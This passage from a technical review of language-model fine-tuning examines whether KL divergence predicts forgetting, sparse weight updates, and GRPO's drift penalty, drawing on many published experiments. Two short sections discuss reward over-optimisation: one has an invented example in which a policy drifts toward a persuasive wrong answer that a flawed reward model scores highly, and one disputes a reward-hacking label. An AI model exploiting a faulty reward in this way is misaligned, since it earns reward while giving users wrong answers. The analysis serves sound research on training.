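Chen and colleagues measured the same forward KL in their own runs, using 100 examples from the evaluation set of each trained task. Each cell below shows the KL, then the average fall in accuracy on other tasks in percentage points, where a negative number means accuracy rose.

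| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SFT on its own answers | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on a 70B model's answers | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on its own answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on a 70B model's answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
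| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six comparisons. Between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six. Over all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

KL predicts the loss even less well across tasks. After training on its own answers, the Llama model lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 on MMLU, but only 6.9 points at a KL of 52.4 on IFEval. GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 70.6 and no loss. A developer therefore can't apply a KL limit that suits one task to another.

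Some of the disagreement may come from how the study measured the two quantities. Chen and colleagues don't give a unit for KL, but values near 1,000 suggest a sum over all the tokens in a response, which would rise with length. Leaving out Countdown raises the correlation in these figures to 0.61. The tests of forgetting also differ between columns, since a model trained on MMLU is tested on IFEval and a model trained on IFEval is tested on MMLU. These problems didn't arise with ParityMNIST, which had one new task and one old one. The law could hold fairly well for a fixed pair of tasks and still fail across pairs.

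### Training on documents

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested how KL divergence relates to performance loss in models that learn new facts from documents. They trained instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two collections: KUP, synthetic news that contradicts what the models know, and BioASQ, biomedical texts. For each model and collection, they correlated the average KL per token on the training documents with the performance loss on IFEval and on MATH-Hard, the harder MATH problems.

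| Model | Documents | IFEval | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four BioASQ correlations are negative, meaning that models with a larger KL tended to forget less. But each of the eight correlations is based on only six data points, and none exceeds the size of about 0.81 needed for the usual level of statistical significance. BioASQ also caused less forgetting than KUP (ordinary fine-tuning left the Llama model's IFEval score unchanged at 85.25%), which leaves less variation for KL to predict. The results weaken the claim that the law holds everywhere, but they can't establish that the relation reverses. None of the runs used RL or trained on mathematics.

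The same study found that the gains from instruction tuning were a better guide to which abilities a model loses. The researchers compared each instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version on seven tests, then measured the losses after further fine-tuning on KUP. Scores generally fell most on the tests where instruction tuning had helped most, with a correlation of 0.83 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.94 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.98 for Llama and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

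Mathematics was among the fragile skills. Instruction tuning had raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on MATH-Hard from 27.4% to 49.9%, and fine-tuning on KUP lowered it to 24.5%. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. The correlations somewhat overstate this, because the earlier gain and the later loss are both calculated from the instruction-tuned score, and a score that was high by chance would inflate both. However, chance error is unlikely to account for a fall of 25 points.

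### KL on the old task's prompts

If forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, the obvious place to measure KL is on the prompts of those tasks. Luo and colleagues make this case in their study of models trained on five tasks in turn, and prove a bound on the loss:

|old accuracy − new accuracy| ≤ B × √( (H/2) × D )

Both accuracies are measured on the old task, one before and one after training on the new task. B is the range of the reward, which is 1 when answers score 0 or 1. H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the average KL per token from the old model to the new one, measured on the old model's responses to old-task prompts. D has the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues' forward KL, so the two proposals differ mainly in which prompts they use.

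The proof starts from the fact that changing the policy can alter the expected reward by at most B times the total variation between the two distributions of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, and the KL of a whole response is the sum of its per-token terms, or H × D. Jensen's inequality then allows the average over prompts to go inside the square root.

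The bound is too loose to predict the loss of accuracy. To guarantee a fall of no more than 5 points, the KL over a whole response would have to stay below 0.005 nats. At 2 nats the bound allows a fall of 100 points. A model can also accumulate a large KL by wording its answers differently, without losing any accuracy. The bound does establish that a model can't forget a task if its behaviour on that task's prompts has stayed the same. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee, and Luo and colleagues consider it a usable substitute only when the old and new tasks are similar.

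*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When training also included examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, it stayed accurate on them while learning the next. A model has to change its answers on a new task to learn it, so some KL divergence on the new prompts is unavoidable, but a model with enough capacity can learn the task without changing its answers to other prompts.

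Luo and colleagues also measured KL on old tasks directly, comparing the GRPO variant GSPO with their own method, continual policy optimisation (CPO), which penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. CPO had the lower KL on old-task prompts at each stage, and the 4B model's final average accuracy was 67.3% with CPO and 55.9% with GSPO. This agrees with the bound, but a comparison of two methods can't show how closely KL tracks forgetting.

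Their ablation helps explain why the total change in the weights predicts so little. Protecting the same number of weights as CPO, but choosing them at random, gave 56.2%, hardly better than no protection, so which weights change evidently matters a great deal. The form of the penalty matters too. A penalty on squared changes to the weights that had moved most reached only 57.4%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to small changes adding up across many weights.

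Measuring KL on old prompts requires examples of the abilities to be preserved, and someone who has those examples can often test accuracy on them instead. Shenfeld and colleagues' proposal is attractive because it needs only the new task's prompts, but the evidence for it is weakest across different tasks.

### Weight updates from the same mathematics solutions

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compares how several losses change a model's weights when the data come from one source. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned and strong at mathematics. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. All runs used LoRA on the attention layers only.

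The offline methods all used these stored solutions. SFT used every solution, right or wrong, and DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect ones. "Offline GRPO" weighted each stored solution by its reward relative to the group average, plus a small constant. The online GRPO run generated its own solutions instead of using the stored ones.

The size of an update below is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The cosine compares the update's direction with that of the SFT update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

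| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2026 | Size of update | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 16.7 | 0 | – |
| SFT | 87.6 | 6.7 | 2.84 | 1 |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3 | 6.7 | not given | about 0.74 |
| DPO | 94.2 | 13.3 | about 0.2 | 0.13 or less |
| Online GRPO | 93.7 | 20.0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

No method clearly improved the model. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, a score near 94% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so DPO and online GRPO are indistinguishable from the base model, but the losses of more than 6 points under SFT and offline GRPO are too large to be sampling error. AIME has only 30 problems, and online GRPO solved just one more than the base model. Elsewhere in the paper, Nikolich and colleagues also report 93.5% on GSM8K and 30.0% on AIME for DPO, which is another reason to treat the AIME scores with caution.

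SFT on correct solutions alone scored about the same as SFT on all solutions, so the wrong solutions were not the main cause of the loss. The style of the solutions is a more likely cause. The SFT model's three correct AIME answers had a median length of 1,100 characters, and none contained a checking step. The DPO model's nine correct answers had a median length of 5,100 characters, and all contained a checking step. SFT may have taught the model to write short solutions without checks, which would resemble the harm from human-written solutions in Huang, Li and colleagues' experiments.

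### What the size and direction of an update can tell

The two methods with small updates kept their accuracy and those in the SFT group lost it. This is consistent with weight change predicting the loss, but the comparison has several confounds, most of which Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge. DPO's learning rate was ten times lower than that of the other offline methods, because higher rates made it diverge. DPO also used about 1,800 pairs, while the others used about 75,000 solutions. With the stated batch size of 32, 1,000 updates took DPO through its pairs about 18 times but covered less than half of SFT's data.

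In a separate test with SFT, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the size of the weight change by a factor of only about three, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain why DPO's weight change was 13 times smaller. The number of distinct examples and the shrinking weight in the DPO loss could explain the rest. It is unclear how much of online GRPO's small weight change comes from the method, because the paper gives its learning rate as both 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 10 × 10⁻⁶, and the run had 600 updates while the offline runs had 1,000.

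The small updates also brought no measurable gain on GSM8K, so the study can't compare the methods at equal levels of improvement. The base model already scored near the maximum, and a weaker model or harder problems would leave more room to learn.

The direction of the weight change is even harder to interpret. SFT, SFT on correct solutions only, and reward-weighted SFT all had cosines of about 0.97 with one another. DFT, a loss that multiplies each token's SFT loss by the probability the model gives that token, had a cosine of only 0.57 with SFT, but its accuracy on GSM8K was about the same.

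Changing the random seed could alter the direction of the weight update more than changing the loss did. Two SFT runs that differed only in seed had updates with a cosine between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate, because LoRA starts from random matrices. Yet averaging the two updates gave a model that worked as well as either, which suggests that they encoded the same solution differently. The seed runs therefore show that two nearly perpendicular updates can produce much the same model. The seed doesn't explain DPO's low cosine with SFT, because the main comparison used one seed throughout. The learning rate doesn't explain it either, since a tenfold change still left a cosine of about 0.55.

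The DPO model's internal representations in the later layers also differed sharply from those of the models trained with offline GRPO and DFT. Nikolich and colleagues treat DPO as the outlier, but the other models may be the ones that moved away from the base model, since the DPO model matched the base model's accuracy and its weights had changed least. Comparing each trained model's representations with the base model's would settle this. The study also didn't measure KL divergence, so it doesn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' law.

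Nikolich and colleagues attribute online GRPO's distinctive direction to on-policy sampling, because offline GRPO, which has a similar loss, stayed much closer to SFT. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about related measurements in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K and MATH, changing one ingredient at a time. They started with SFT on given solutions, switched to correct model-generated solutions, then subtracted the group average from the reward, and finally used online GRPO.

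They tracked how evenly each LoRA update spread over its available directions and how fast those directions rotated during training. GRPO concentrated the update in fewer directions at every learning rate, while SFT spread it out at moderate learning rates. At small learning rates, GRPO's directions rotated faster than SFT's. Both differences appeared as soon as the group average was subtracted, and switching from stored to online responses added little.

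The two studies may be compatible, since one compared directions between methods and the other followed how each update changed over time. When Nikolich and colleagues moved from offline to online GRPO, they also replaced a teacher's solutions with the model's own, so some of the change in direction may come from who wrote the solutions rather than how recent they were. Training the 4B model on its own stored solutions with the offline GRPO loss would separate these two effects.

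### Whether reinforcement learning changes only a few weights

RL may also have mild side effects because it leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL updates are sparse while SFT updates are dense. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) later used a method that allows for rounding and found that typically 0.6% to 18.8% of weights were unchanged after SFT, compared with 36% to 92% after RL.

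Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity in their own runs to bfloat16, the number format that most training software uses to save memory. Bfloat16 has only 7 bits for the fractional part, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near a weight of 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, and a change of less than half that rounds back to the original value. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical optimiser step changes a weight by about 0.000003 at most. It would take about 20 such steps in the same direction to reach the next value, and if the program stores only the rounded weight, each step is lost to rounding before the next can add to it. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, a rate more typical of SFT, two steps are enough.

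When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. All the methods they tested also produced full-rank changes, so none confined its updates to a small set of directions.

Two papers on copying weights between machines support the rounding explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that gradients in RL are dense and that the number of stored weights that change depends mainly on the learning rate. In its tests, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so RL normally runs at rates where rounding hides most changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared successive copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model during RL. Fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights changed between copies, but the underlying 32-bit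 update was not sparse in this way. In a 16-bit format with 10 fractional bits, the share rose to 2.4%.

The number of changed weights therefore depends on the learning rate and the number format as well as the training method. RL's updates look sparse after rounding because they are small. Removing the sparsity left performance unchanged, so sparsity probably does not protect old abilities.

### Which tokens shift

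RL does appear to change the model's output selectively. *Sparse but Critical* found that most next-token distributions hardly change after RL, even without a drift penalty. On the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, SFT shifted the distributions at a much larger share of positions, throughout the response. After RL, the average shift was largest near the beginning, where the overall approach is set, and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer.

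Numbers, operators and other fixed parts of mathematical notation mostly kept their probabilities. Large shifts were more common at connecting words, terms that steer the reasoning, and some fragments of equations. But the kind of word alone is a poor predictor of a large shift. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly shifted positions, but its probability hardly changed in most places where it occurred.

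To test whether the few large shifts produce the gain in accuracy, the researchers let one model write a solution but took the next token from the other model wherever the two disagreed strongly. The figures below are for AIME 2024. SimpleRL is an RL recipe that uses GRPO more cautiously, and DAPO is a GRPO variant that allows larger changes.

| Main writer | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
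|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with SimpleRL tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL model, with base tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| Base model, with DAPO tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO model, with base tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

Replacing a few dozen of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's was enough to raise its accuracy to SimpleRL's level, and replacing a few dozen of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's was enough to remove the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so the gain didn't depend on a single token. The base model's replacement tokens were mostly reasonable continuations, but they led to worse solutions.

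Even at the strongly shifted positions, RL mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This fits the view that RL mainly makes existing reasoning more likely, though the less common cases where it promotes unlikely tokens may still matter for some problems.

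These results suggest a reason why average KL predicts forgetting imperfectly. Large shifts at a few decision points and small changes of wording everywhere could produce the same average, but they need not have the same side effects. *Sparse but Critical* did not test whether models with sparser shifts forget less. A test would compare the other abilities of models with equal KL and equal gains in mathematics but different patterns of token shifts.

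## Training with and without a penalty for drift

GRPO's drift penalty makes sense if moving away from the reference model does harm that the reward doesn't capture. KL divergence predicts that harm only roughly, and many recent recipes for mathematics set the penalty to zero. Removing it seems to do little harm in short runs with an exact answer checker, but the evidence is less reassuring for long or unstable runs and for rewards that a model can exploit.

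### What a value of β implies

Suppose training produces two checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The first has an accuracy of 0.62 and a KL of 3.0 nats from the base model, and the second has an accuracy of 0.60 and a KL of 0.4 nats. Without a penalty for drift, the first scores higher. Subtracting β times the KL gives scores of 0.62 − 3.0β and 0.60 − 0.4β, which are equal when β is 0.02/2.6, or about 0.0077. With any larger β, the second scores higher.

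Published values fall on both sides of this threshold. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, where the scores are 0.50 and 0.58. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed DeepSeek-R1 and used 0.001 for ordinary GRPO, where the scores are 0.617 and 0.600.

These values do not carry over exactly, because GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation within the group but does not rescale the penalty. Relative to raw accuracy, the penalty's weight is therefore β times that standard deviation. A β of 0.04 acts like 0.02 when half the answers are correct, but when only 2% are correct it acts like 0.0056, which is below the threshold in the example.

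This calculation uses the KL over a whole response. If a log averages KL over tokens, the logged values for 500-token answers would be 0.006 and 0.0008 instead of 3.0 and 0.4. Using those averages in the same formula would give a threshold of about 3.8.

The formula also does not show whether the extra 2.6 nats did any harm. If both checkpoints do equally well on other tests, there is little reason to give up accuracy for a lower KL. But with 500 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. In that case, it is reasonable to choose the checkpoint with the lower KL.

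### Exact answer checking in short runs

DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO (a version of GRPO that removes a bias related to response length) all leave out the penalty. According to Lu and colleagues, their developers argue that the penalty may limit reasoning by keeping the model too close to the reference. The penalty also requires a full copy of the reference model in memory, which *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) gives as a reason some developers abandoned it.

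The argument for dropping the penalty is stronger when the checker is exact. A learned reward model may give misleading scores to responses unlike its training data, which is a reason to keep the policy near familiar text. A program that compares the final answer with the known one is equally reliable however far the policy has moved, but it does not measure the model's other abilities.

Huang and colleagues removed the penalty from DASH, their fast version of GRPO, and trained three pretrained-only Qwen 2.5 models on MATH problems.

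| Model | Test | Before training | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | MATH-500 | 22.6 | 27.2 | 31.4 |
| 0.5B | GSM8K | 30.3 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.8 |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 58.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 66.0 | 64.6 | 60.0 |

Removing the penalty raised five of the six scores. The exception was the 3B model's score on GSM8K, which was not in the training data. The model finished 6 points below its starting score without the penalty and 1.4 points below with it. This 4.6-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. It could still reflect variation between runs, because there was apparently only one run per setting.

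The gains on MATH-500, which range from 1.8 to 4.2 points, are uncertain because a change unrelated to the penalty moved the 0.5B model's score by a similar amount. In runs without DASH's filter for small advantages, doubling the number of examples per GPU raised the model's accuracy from 27.4% to 31.8%.

The strength of the penalty is also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues list no value for β. They used the defaults of Hugging Face's training library for any setting they didn't list, and Lu and colleagues give the library's original default for β as 0.04. If the DASH runs used 0.04, the comparison is between no penalty and a fairly strong one, and the result may not apply to a β of 0.001.

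Training without the penalty took 14% to 22% less time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to shorter responses, and suggest that penalised models write longer reasoning to make up for the constraint. Some of the saving presumably came from not running the reference model. For the 3B model, the unpenalised version also had higher pass@k at small k, and the gap closed as k grew. Yue and colleagues had found that a small penalty lowered pass@128, so neither study suggests that the penalty helps a model keep a wide range of solutions.

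Chen and colleagues tested whether the penalty explains why GRPO forgets so little. They trained Llama and Qwen models on IFEval, MMLU and Countdown with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance between gains on the trained task and losses elsewhere was similar in both versions, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The runs were short, with between 190 and 310 updates over two epochs if the listed batch sizes count problems.

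Chen and colleagues don't explain the IFEval exception, but it may have to do with the reward. A program can check whether a reply stays under a word limit but not whether it is useful, so a model can earn full reward in ways that damage its ordinary answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' results are more relevant to mathematics. Their GRPO models improved without a drift penalty and kept nearly all their other abilities.

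### Long runs and training collapse

Long training runs often collapse, meaning that accuracy drops sharply and does not recover. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on 8,523 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty, and saw existing GRPO-type methods collapse after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, or about 6 to 23 passes through the data at 128 problems per step. Entropy often jumped sharply when training collapsed, meaning that the next-token probabilities suddenly became much more spread out.

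Raising the penalty weight β from 0.001 to 0.04 delayed the collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than Lu and colleagues' own method. They attribute this to a strong penalty restricting exploration. A model that changes more slowly would probably collapse later anyway, so the delay alone does not show that the penalty made training sounder. Comparing the two runs at the same accuracy would be a better test.

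The paper's own method, PrAg-PO, has no penalty for drift. For each problem it draws one of 13 prompt templates at random (35 for the distilled DeepSeek model) and adds a reward for following that template's format. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy kept improving for more than 2,000 training steps. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, β = 0.001 | DAPO, no penalty | PrAg-PO, no penalty |
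|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.9 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2 | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

The methods without a penalty did best, but they differ from GRPO in other ways. DAPO, for instance, allows larger increases in a token's probability before clipping applies. Lu and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its scores on these benchmarks. Longer runs have more checkpoints to choose from, which favours PrAg-PO. When the researchers removed the format rewards but kept the varied prompts, the model ignored the templates and collapsed at about 1,500 steps.

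Melo and colleagues deliberately provoked collapse by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with a learning rate five times their standard one and a batch one-twelfth of the size. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE all learned faster at first, then fell well below the base model. Of the penalty weights (β) they tried with GRPO, only 1.0, which is 25 times the value in the original GRPO work, helped to prevent the collapse, and it reduced accuracy.

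### Collapse in spite of a penalty

A weak penalty may not prevent collapse even at ordinary settings. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time but kept a penalty of 0.005. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems using LoRA, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. These are the GSM8K scores, with RAFT, which has no penalty, for comparison:

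| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 37.9 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 43.0 | 71.0 |
| GRPO without clipping | 53.1 | 43.3 | 72.7 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 35.6 | 41.3 | 70.6 |
| RAFT | 14.1 | 41.8 | 67.0 |

When the 0.5B model learned only from positive advantages, its responses shrank to a minimal length within 20 steps, and its reward fell as they shrank. Carrino and colleagues call this reward hacking, but that term usually means earning reward without doing the task, and this model was not exploiting the reward.

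A bias in the loss may be a better explanation. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so it reinforces each token in a short correct answer more than each token in a long one. Negative advantages partly offset this because they penalize the tokens in short wrong answers most. Removing them leaves only the pressure towards shorter answers, and a drift penalty with β = 0.005 may be too weak to counter it.

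Results from the larger models only modestly support Carrino and colleagues' conclusion that negative examples are essential. The 1.5B model trained on positive advantages alone scored 0.4 points below GRPO on GSM8K and 3.2 points below it on MATH. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT++, which learned only from correct answers, also came close to GRPO.

The same study concludes that clipping is unnecessary, since the version without it beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons across nine benchmarks, with one tie. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the version without clipping would win at least 17 of the 26 untied comparisons about 8% of the time. The listed settings omit the number of updates GRPO made per batch. If it made only one, clipping had no effect and the two methods' results differed only by chance. The study did not test the penalty for drift,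 because both methods kept it.

A fixed reference model did not stop responses from becoming extremely short in Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO runs either. This is surprising, because a fixed reference should correct the shortening by giving more weight to pairs that prefer the long answer. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of short answers by 20 relative to the reference and lowered that of long answers by 20, and β is 0.1. A pair that prefers the short answer then has a margin of 40 and a gradient weight of σ(−4), or 0.018. A pair that prefers the long answer has a margin of −40 and a weight of 0.982, about 55 times as large.

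The correction works only if the data contain pairs in which the long answer is right and the short one is wrong. Such pairs become rare once a model has almost stopped writing long answers, which may be why the fixed reference failed. A KL penalty in RL applies to every response the model writes, so it does not depend on pairs.

### Errors in the penalty's gradient

Ablations test the penalty in the code, which may differ from the one in the formula. For example, GRPO's usual penalty is meant to be a reverse KL divergence, but Shah and colleagues showed that it has the gradient of the forward KL. A poor result with this penalty therefore does not prove that a correctly computed reverse KL would do as badly.

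Melo and colleagues describe another problem, which is that the gradient of reverse KL weights each sampled token by log(π/π_ref), plus a constant whose contribution averages out to zero. This weight grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. They also observed very large gradients in runs with the penalty. Most training programs scale down a gradient that is too large, but this leaves its direction unchanged, so a few extreme tokens can still determine the direction of the whole update.

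The k₃ loss has a different weak point. Its weight is 1 − r, where r is the reference probability divided by the current one. This never exceeds 1 when the reference probability is tiny, but it becomes enormous in the opposite case:

| Current probability | Reference probability | Weight from log(π/π_ref) | Weight from k₃ in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | −10.8 | −49,999 |

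Multiplying by a β of 0.04 reduces a weight of 10.8 to 0.43, which is smaller than a typical advantage, and a weight of 49,999 to 2,000. The model has only a one-in-a-million chance of sampling a token with the larger weight, but a batch of 1,000 responses with 1,000 tokens each contains a million tokens. If Melo and colleagues used the k₃ loss that is standard for GRPO, tokens like the one in the second row are a more likely cause of their largest gradients than the case they describe.

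### Rewards that a model can exploit

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, typically as KL grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented it in 2022 by training against one reward model and judging the results with a larger one. In their RL runs, a KL penalty did not improve the larger model's score at a given KL, so it worked much like stopping training early. Rafailov and colleagues reported a similar rise and fall in quality for DPO and related losses in 2024.

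An invented problem shows how this can happen even with a penalty. Suppose the base model writes a correct answer 50% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 49% of the time and a persuasive wrong answer 1% of the time. A learned reward model scores them 1, 0 and 1.5. The formula for the optimum of penalised RL gives these results:

| β | Average reward | True accuracy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
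| Base model | 0.52 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 72% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 88% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 80% | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 25% | 3.05 |
| 0.04 | 1.50 | 0.02% | 4.60 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first, because most of the extra probability goes to correct answers. Below a β of about 0.3, the persuasive wrong answer gains probability faster than the correct ones do. At a β of 0.04, that wrong answer has nearly all the probability, and the average reward is at its highest.

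If an answer checker makes the same mistake but can only give 1 or 0, correct answers and persuasive wrong ones get the same reward. The optimum then keeps their original ratio of 50 to 1 for any positive β, and accuracy approaches 98% as β falls. Without a penalty, a policy that always writes the persuasive wrong answer gets the same reward as one that is always right. In theory, then, even a small penalty guards against a checker's rare faults, but a much larger one is needed when a reward model scores some mistakes above correct answers.

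The mathematics ablations above do not test this prediction, because none of them used a reward known to be faulty. Chaudhry's control runs show that a poor reward can lower accuracy, but not whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

### A reward that leaves out other abilities

A reward can measure mathematics accurately without measuring anything else the model does. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads both images and text, on 20,000 questions, many of them visual mathematics problems. The reward combined correctness and format. The tests in the table, MathVista and MathVerse, consist of mathematics problems with images.

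| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with a fixed penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty that depends on difficulty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

Dropping the fixed penalty improved both scores, but the model without a penalty did worse than the penalised model on general tests of image understanding. Its MathVista accuracy also began to fall later in training, while the penalised model's kept rising slowly. Hong and colleagues attribute both problems to forgetting, though the fall in MathVista accuracy could also be a form of instability.

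The penalty did not prevent every drop in accuracy. On MathVista's statistical reasoning questions, the penalised model scored 69.4%, compared with 73.8% before training and 78.1% after training without a penalty.

These results conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that the penalty made little difference to forgetting. The type of model may partly explain the conflict, since Luo and colleagues also saw GRPO cause substantial forgetting in models that take images as input. Experiments on text alone may therefore understate the risk of training these models without the penalty.

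The last row of the table comes from a method that relaxes the penalty on hard problems, where theory predicts that a fixed penalty limits accuracy most. The method multiplies β by 1 − exp(2.718 × (d − 1)) for correct answers, where d is the fraction of the group's answers that are wrong, and leaves β unchanged for wrong answers. In a group of eight, the factor is 0.87 when six answers are correct, 0.74 when four are, and 0.29 when only one is.

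This gave the best MathVista score of the four, but the choice of function mattered a lot. A straight line reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint, no better than having no penalty, while a cubic reached 64.6%. Comparing functions by their peak test scores also overstates the best one's performance. The final version of the method, which adds a penalty for long wrong answers, also raised scores on the two general benchmarks, from 54.1% to 61.3% on MMStar and from 47.6% to 48.9% on MMMU.

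### Other ways to limit drift

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. The penalty then limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(reward/β), so n rounds produce the same policy as one round with β/n. For example, ten rounds with β = 1 end at the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. A developer who wants to protect the base model's abilities still has to measure drift from the base model, not from the latest reference.

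LoRA limits the rank of a weight change but not its size, so the change can still alter the output completely. The 0.5B model in Carrino and colleagues' study also collapsed when trained with LoRA and a penalty, and the SFT model that lost accuracy in Nikolich and colleagues' experiments used LoRA too. LoRA saves memory, but these results give no reason to rely on it to limit drift.

Early stopping works well against a collapse that comes late, if the developer saves checkpoints and tests them on problems not used in the final evaluation. Unlike a strong penalty, it does not reduce accuracy before the stopping point. It helps less when the losses begin earlier or affect abilities that the developer does not test. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, stopping the unpenalised run at its MathVista peak would have kept the gain in mathematics but might not have prevented the loss on general tests.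 Choosing checkpoints by their scores on old tasks, as Joshi and colleagues chose SFT settings, addresses that loss directly.

Another approach limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch. GRPO's clipping is meant to do this, but Melo and colleagues found that, under their aggressive settings, the usual ε of 0.2 was too loose to prevent collapse when they reused each batch two or five times. Tighter clipping made training more stable but reduced accuracy, and this trade-off worsened with more reuse.

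Their alternative, curvature-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), leaves individual tokens out of an update if their estimated effects exceed set thresholds. It uses the model's last layer to estimate how much an update on each token would shift the policy and change the expected reward. The share of tokens CAPO rejected peaked at about 8% early in training and later fell to less than 2%. CAPO stayed stable under the settings that made GRPO collapse.

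CAPO matched the accuracy of GRPO with standard settings using one-thirtieth as many generated responses on MATH, and one-ninth as many for average accuracy across eight benchmarks. Part of that saving comes from the aggressive settings, because GRPO also learned faster under them before it collapsed. CAPO's estimates of policy shift are rough, and their rank correlation with the measured KL is only 0.46 to 0.62, but the method only needs them to identify the largest shifts.

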